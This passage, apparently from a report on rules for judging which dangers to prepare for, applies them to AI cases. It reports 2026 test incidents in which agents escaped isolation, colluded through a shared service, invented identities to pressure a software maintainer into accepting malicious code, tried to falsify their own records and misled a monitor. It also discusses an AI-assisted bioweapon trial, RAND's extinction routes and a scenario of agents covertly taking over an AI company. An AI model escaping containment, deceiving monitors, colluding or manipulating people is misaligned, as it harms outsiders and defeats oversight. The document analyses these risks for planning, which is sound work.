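The third organisation was the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which testers had deliberately allowed internet access. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

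All three organisations were testing models that lacked some of the safeguards in the versions ordinary users get. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in normal use.

### What could a planner have known in 2025?

Several documents from before 2026 described parts of these events:

- OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, from September 2024, reported a hacking exercise whose target had failed to start. The model found a fault in the test system and used it to get the answer. OpenAI called this benign, but also an example of a model gathering more resources when its goal proved impossible.
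- *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, which Hammond and colleagues published in February 2025, warned that AI agents might collude in ways their developers did not want.
- California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, listed cyberattacks by a model without meaningful human oversight among the causes of catastrophe.

None of the three described hundreds of supposedly isolated agents attacking another company over a test score. But a planner who put them together would have had most of the parts. (The damage was also far below California's threshold for a catastrophe, so the case tests whether the rules would have admitted an early warning, not a disaster on that scale.)

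Betz's classification would have kept the scenario, because nobody had refuted it. Curry's count of borderline assumptions might have ranked it lower, because it depended on three that experts in 2025 could have disputed: the isolation would fail, separate agents would cooperate, and they would attack an outsider. But these assumptions were connected, because impossible tasks gave many agents the same reason to look for a workaround, and one shared software service let them leave messages and escape their isolation. Counting them separately would repeat the mistake of treating the loss of the grid and the generators at Fukushima as unrelated.

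Whether a probability cut-off excludes a danger depends on what the planner counts. Anthropic's first review found six runs with a break-in among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. A cut-off of 1 in 10,000 per run would have excluded the danger, although Anthropic ran enough tests for it to happen six times. AISI's figure was 10 runs in 122, or about 1 in 12, in an exercise with open internet access and a different task. Nobody had either figure in 2025. A planner who instead estimated the chance of at least one such incident in a year would probably have put it well above any cut-off regulators use.

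A rule requiring a known mechanism would have admitted the case, since people could state each step and had already seen a model get round a broken exercise. They might still have got the agents' motive wrong. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, had assumed that the agents were after the answers. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) explains that they had already worked out how to produce the answers and were worried that the scorer would check how they had got them. A planner who expected the agents to steal the answers would have written down the wrong motive but still chosen the right precaution, because keeping agents off the internet works in either case.

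A scenario ensemble might have done best. Anthropic says it had never tested a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. A computer that varied those two features independently would have produced the combination, if someone had listed both. Preparation would also have passed the break-even test easily. If proper isolation cost $2 million and would prevent a $40 million incident, the break-even probability would be 5 per cent, and after the o1 episode many informed people could have believed the chance was that high.

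General capabilities, such as monitoring backed by staff who act on alerts, would have helped whatever the agents were trying to do. AISI's ordinary security monitoring detected the unusual traffic, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert, although the behaviour had begun three days earlier. At OpenAI, an alert on 27 June led staff to a hacking test in which agents were using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or did not act on.

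So each rule would have counted the incidents, in some form, as worth preparing for, and a better rule would probably not have prevented them. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A planner can apply a sound rule correctly and still have the wrong list of dangers a year later. For AI, it would make sense to reconsider excluded dangers with every new generation of models, even if no one has reported a problem.

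### AI help for novices in the laboratory

Researchers have measured part of the danger from AI-assisted biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 participants who had little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both attempted tasks that together stood in for the work of producing a virus. The main outcome was completing the core of that work, which 5.2 per cent of the AI group and 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group did.

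Those percentages represent about four and five people, so the trial provides little evidence about the main outcome. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better. The AI could have nearly doubled the success rate without the trial detecting it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

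The trial also used models from the middle of 2025. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reported that people planning such work got more help from it than from earlier models, though their plans still contained errors that would make them fail. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help attackers who were already well resourced, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. These are a developer's assessments of its own products, and they don't measure how well a novice would do in a laboratory.

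The scenario passes mechanism-based screening because people can state every step from a helpful model to an outbreak, and the trial rules out none of them. The trial was small, so its failure to find an effect doesn't show that there is none. The scenario is also possible on any reasonable grading.

A probability cut-off gives no clear answer because the trial measured only one step toward an epidemic. A planner would also need to know how many people want to cause one, how many could get the materials, and how often they would fail for other reasons.

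The break-even test shows how far the evidence is from settling the matter. Suppose that safeguards on AI models cost $100 million a year and that a severe pandemic would cost $10 trillion. The safeguards would be worth buying if they lowered the yearly chance of a pandemic by

$100 million / $10 trillion = 1 in 100,000

A trial too small to distinguish no help from a near doubling of a novice's success can't show whether the safeguards work. A trial ten times larger couldn't either, because it would still measure only how much AI helps novices. Rather than wait for one, it seems better for a government to buy the cheap safeguards and to judge the expensive ones partly by whether they would help against natural diseases, as surveillance for new outbreaks would.

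### RAND's study of extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which RAND published in May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon hoped to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. They examined three routes to extinction and asked whether an AI system that was trying to kill everyone could succeed, but not whether it would try.

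In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains what they found on each route:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Engineered disease.** A combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the system would still have to find and kill communities that had isolated themselves.
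- **Deliberate heating of the planet.** Ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live. A few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases would not.

Extinction is a demanding standard, as the arithmetic for disease shows. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could revive the species. To leave only 5,000, it would have to kill about 99.99994 per cent. But The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's warning that a less lethal disease might be enough if an attacker also aimed nuclear weapons at the survivors. A small surviving population would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

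The researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear weapons, but they could not rule it out for disease. They called the third route, the greenhouse gases, a true extinction threat and a "potential falsification" of their hypothesis, though they were unsure how AI would be instrumental in it. On all three routes, the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough, and the ability to keep going without human maintainers.

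This mechanism-based screening is more careful than usual, and it ruled out something specific. But the word "conclusively" in the hypothesis puts most of the burden of proof on those who fear extinction. The study found one route that it could not rule out and another that would work if someone carried it out. A reader who started from the opposite hypothesis, that extinction is possible until somebody refutes it, could take the same findings as support.

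In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on such dangers, objected that an AI system would not need to kill everyone directly. It pointed out that conquerors usually kill only enough people to make the rest give in. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people. Once an AI system was in control, it could take as long as it liked to kill the remaining people.

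The Dutch example makes the argument look stronger than it is, since a German army had already fought its way to Rotterdam by then. But the general point is sound. RAND's strongest reason for optimism is that isolated survivors are hard to reach, and this difficulty matters less if the attacker already governs them and has centuries to reach them.

A route through control still needs a mechanism, which the objectors mostly don't specify. Cotra, who later supplied one, thinks agents could set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, draw newer and more capable models into it, and gradually take over the company's research and security. Governments and armed forces might depend on the company's systems by then. In August 2026, she expected that agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within six months. The later steps are speculative, but critics can dispute any step in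 the sequence, and researchers can look for hidden operations.

Estimates of the overall probability of extinction from AI don't help much. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. If a planner accepts the figures that researchers and forecasters give, extinction is far above a cut-off of 1 in a million. If the planner rejects every figure as unsound, they can't apply the cut-off, and dropping the scenario for that reason would repeat what TEPCO did with the tsunami estimate.

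Vermeer opposes halting AI as a precaution. He says a halt would make sense only if people cared little about AI's benefits, and that they don't. This is very close to one of Gardiner's conditions for worst-case reasoning, that the planner cares little about gains beyond the safe minimum, and Vermeer is right that AI doesn't meet it. But a halt could still be right, because people who care a great deal about the benefits may still give them up if the danger is large enough. Vermeer doesn't say how likely extinction would have to be to justify a halt.

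The break-even test won't settle the dispute. At $10 million for each of 8 billion lives, a halt that cost $10 trillion would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of extinction by 1 in 8,000. Nobody can estimate the effect of a halt that precisely, or be sure that it wouldn't raise some other risk by as much.

Vermeer's positive recommendations avoid the problem. He would reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most powerful greenhouse gases and improve surveillance for pandemics. These steps lower the risk whether the attacker is an AI system or a person. He also supports AI safety research because it would help against smaller and more certain harms. These are good choices for a limited budget, but they protect against the routes RAND examined and do little about a system that first takes control some other way.

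### A danger with no stated mechanism

Some people who worry about AI think that asking for a mechanism is the wrong demand. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

- Planners can block only the routes to disaster that they can describe.
- A system more capable than the planners could find routes that they can't describe.
- If its aims conflict with theirs, it will use a route that they have left open.
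- So the lack of a known mechanism is no evidence of safety.

In the usual illustration, an amateur playing the best chess program can be sure of losing without being able to predict the winning move. If the amateur could predict it, the program would have to win some other way. On this view, RAND's method was bound to fail because it relied on three people to work out what something much cleverer than they are would do.

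The chess player's confidence comes from the vast number of games in which programs have beaten people, under rules that both sides know. No such record exists for a contest between AI and humanity, and real plans, unlike chess moves, need materials, time and access. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's article similarly replied that even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools, and that critics of RAND should name at least one strategy it had missed.

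In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that people conflate several different reasons for assuming the worst. One applies when something is actively searching for flaws in a plan, which makes even a rare weakness a likely point of failure. Another is that researchers can find it easier to judge whether a proposal could ever fail than how often it would. A third is that people tend to be too optimistic about their plans, and imagining failure corrects for this.

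Of the three reasons, only the one about an active search supports the argument from a superior adversary. The other two are advice about how to do research, and they would be good advice even if AI were harmless. Assuming the worst can help engineers build a better system, but it doesn't show that a threat exists or that a government should spend a large share of its budget preparing for it.

One objection is that the argument would justify any fear. A hostile alien civilisation or a sufficiently clever secret society could also find a means that we haven't thought of. Much like the mugger's victim, someone who accepts the argument without conditions has no way to reject these fears.

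A reasonable compromise is to require a mechanism by which the adversary could arise, but not one for its final move. Planners can ask whether a system is more capable than the people guarding it, whether its training could give it aims that conflict with theirs, and whether it has access to anything that matters. There is evidence on these questions, but nobody has comparable evidence for the aliens. RAND's four requirements are a more detailed version of the same idea.

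The 2026 incidents provide some of that evidence for AI. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown software flaws, and METR's investigators learned only on their second-to-last day on the case that agents had been working on ways to falsify their own records. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had succeeded in a small way. But Anthropic says its models got in by basic means, such as weak passwords. The experts were surprised mostly by how the agents combined familiar kinds of attack and how many of them cooperated. A planner could have prepared for "an agent escapes through some flaw in our software" without knowing which flaw.

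A worst-case assumption also takes much less work to prepare for when it applies to a particular system in a particular setting. If testers assume that a model will try to escape, they only have to work out what it could do with the tools and connections available to it. AISI makes this kind of assumption when it now says that containment should not depend on a model choosing not to test its boundaries. Anthropic has good reason to make the same assumption for monitoring, because one of its new monitors, itself an AI system, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident after accepting the model's reasoning that the whole environment was a simulation.

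### Where the rules disagree

| Rule | Agents attack outsiders (judged from 2025) | AI helps novices make biological weapons | AI causes human extinction | A superior system uses an unknown means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded possibility | Admits, though Curry's count might rank it low | Admits | Admits, as an unverified possibility | Betz admits it; Curry has no assumptions to count |
| Probability cut-off | Admits by the year, but perhaps not by the run | No clear verdict, with one link measured | Admits if the planner accepts expert estimates | No verdict |
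| Known mechanism | Admits | Admits | Admits disease and greenhouse gases, drops nuclear war alone | Excludes, unless a mechanism for the adversary is enough |
| Scenario ensemble with a break-even test | Admits | Admits cheap safeguards | Admits almost any precaution | Cannot model it, and admits almost anything if someone adds it by hand |
| General capabilities | Funds isolation, monitoring and the power to stop a test | Funds disease surveillance and hospitals | Funds prevention that is useful anyway | Funds limits on what any system can reach |

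The rules agree most about the two cases with the most evidence. They disagree about the case of harm by unknown means because they treat ignorance differently. Betz keeps such a scenario if nobody can refute it, but a planner who requires a mechanism drops it because nobody can describe how the harm would happen. Either choice could be a mistake, and which mistake is worse depends on the precaution. Disconnecting a test from the internet disrupts little, so a vague fear may be enough to justify it. Halting a technology is far more disruptive, so someone who proposes it should have to say more about how the harm would happen.

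The cut-off and the break-even test can also disagree about extinction. A planner who put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 million would not prepare for it under a cut-off of 1 in a million. The planner would, however, pay $1 billion under the break-even test for a precaution that removed most of that risk.

General capabilities look strongest in the table because a planner can acquire them without deciding whether a particular scenario deserves preparation. But only prevention helps against extinction, and choosing what to prevent requires some view of how the danger would arise.

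### Why one success proves little

All five rules would have counted the agent incidents as worth preparing for, but that is little evidence that they work unless they would also have excluded most of the scenarios that never happened. One reader of Cotra's article listed seven ways AI might take over, including nanotechnology, persuasion and a sudden robot coup. None of the seven has happened, but a rule that accepted any scenario someone described would have included them all, along with the attack on Hugging Face.

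The warnings from 2024 and 2025 look clearer now because we know which passages to pick out. Even after OpenAI had disclosed the attack, Cotra was wrong about its scale, the amount of communication, the agents' aims, their willingness to risk their own tasks for the group, and their efforts to alter records.

In a fairer test, researchers would draw up a fixed list of scenarios from documents published before a certain date, have people apply each rule without knowing what happened next, and count the misses and false alarms. For example, the list might contain 100 scenarios, five of which come true.

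| | Scenarios admitted | Came true among those admitted | Came true but excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose rule | 95 | 5 | 0 |
| Strict rule | 20 | 4 | 1 |

The loose rule missed none of the scenarios that happened, but a planner who followed it would have prepared for 19 scenarios for each one that did. The strict rule missed one, but a planner who followed it would have prepared for only five scenarios for each one that happened. Most planners would prefer the strict rule unless the scenario it missed was a catastrophe.

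Nobody can run this test for extinction. A scenario with a 5 per cent chance usually won't happen, so a planner wasn't necessarily wrong to admit it if it doesn't, and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to correct the rule.
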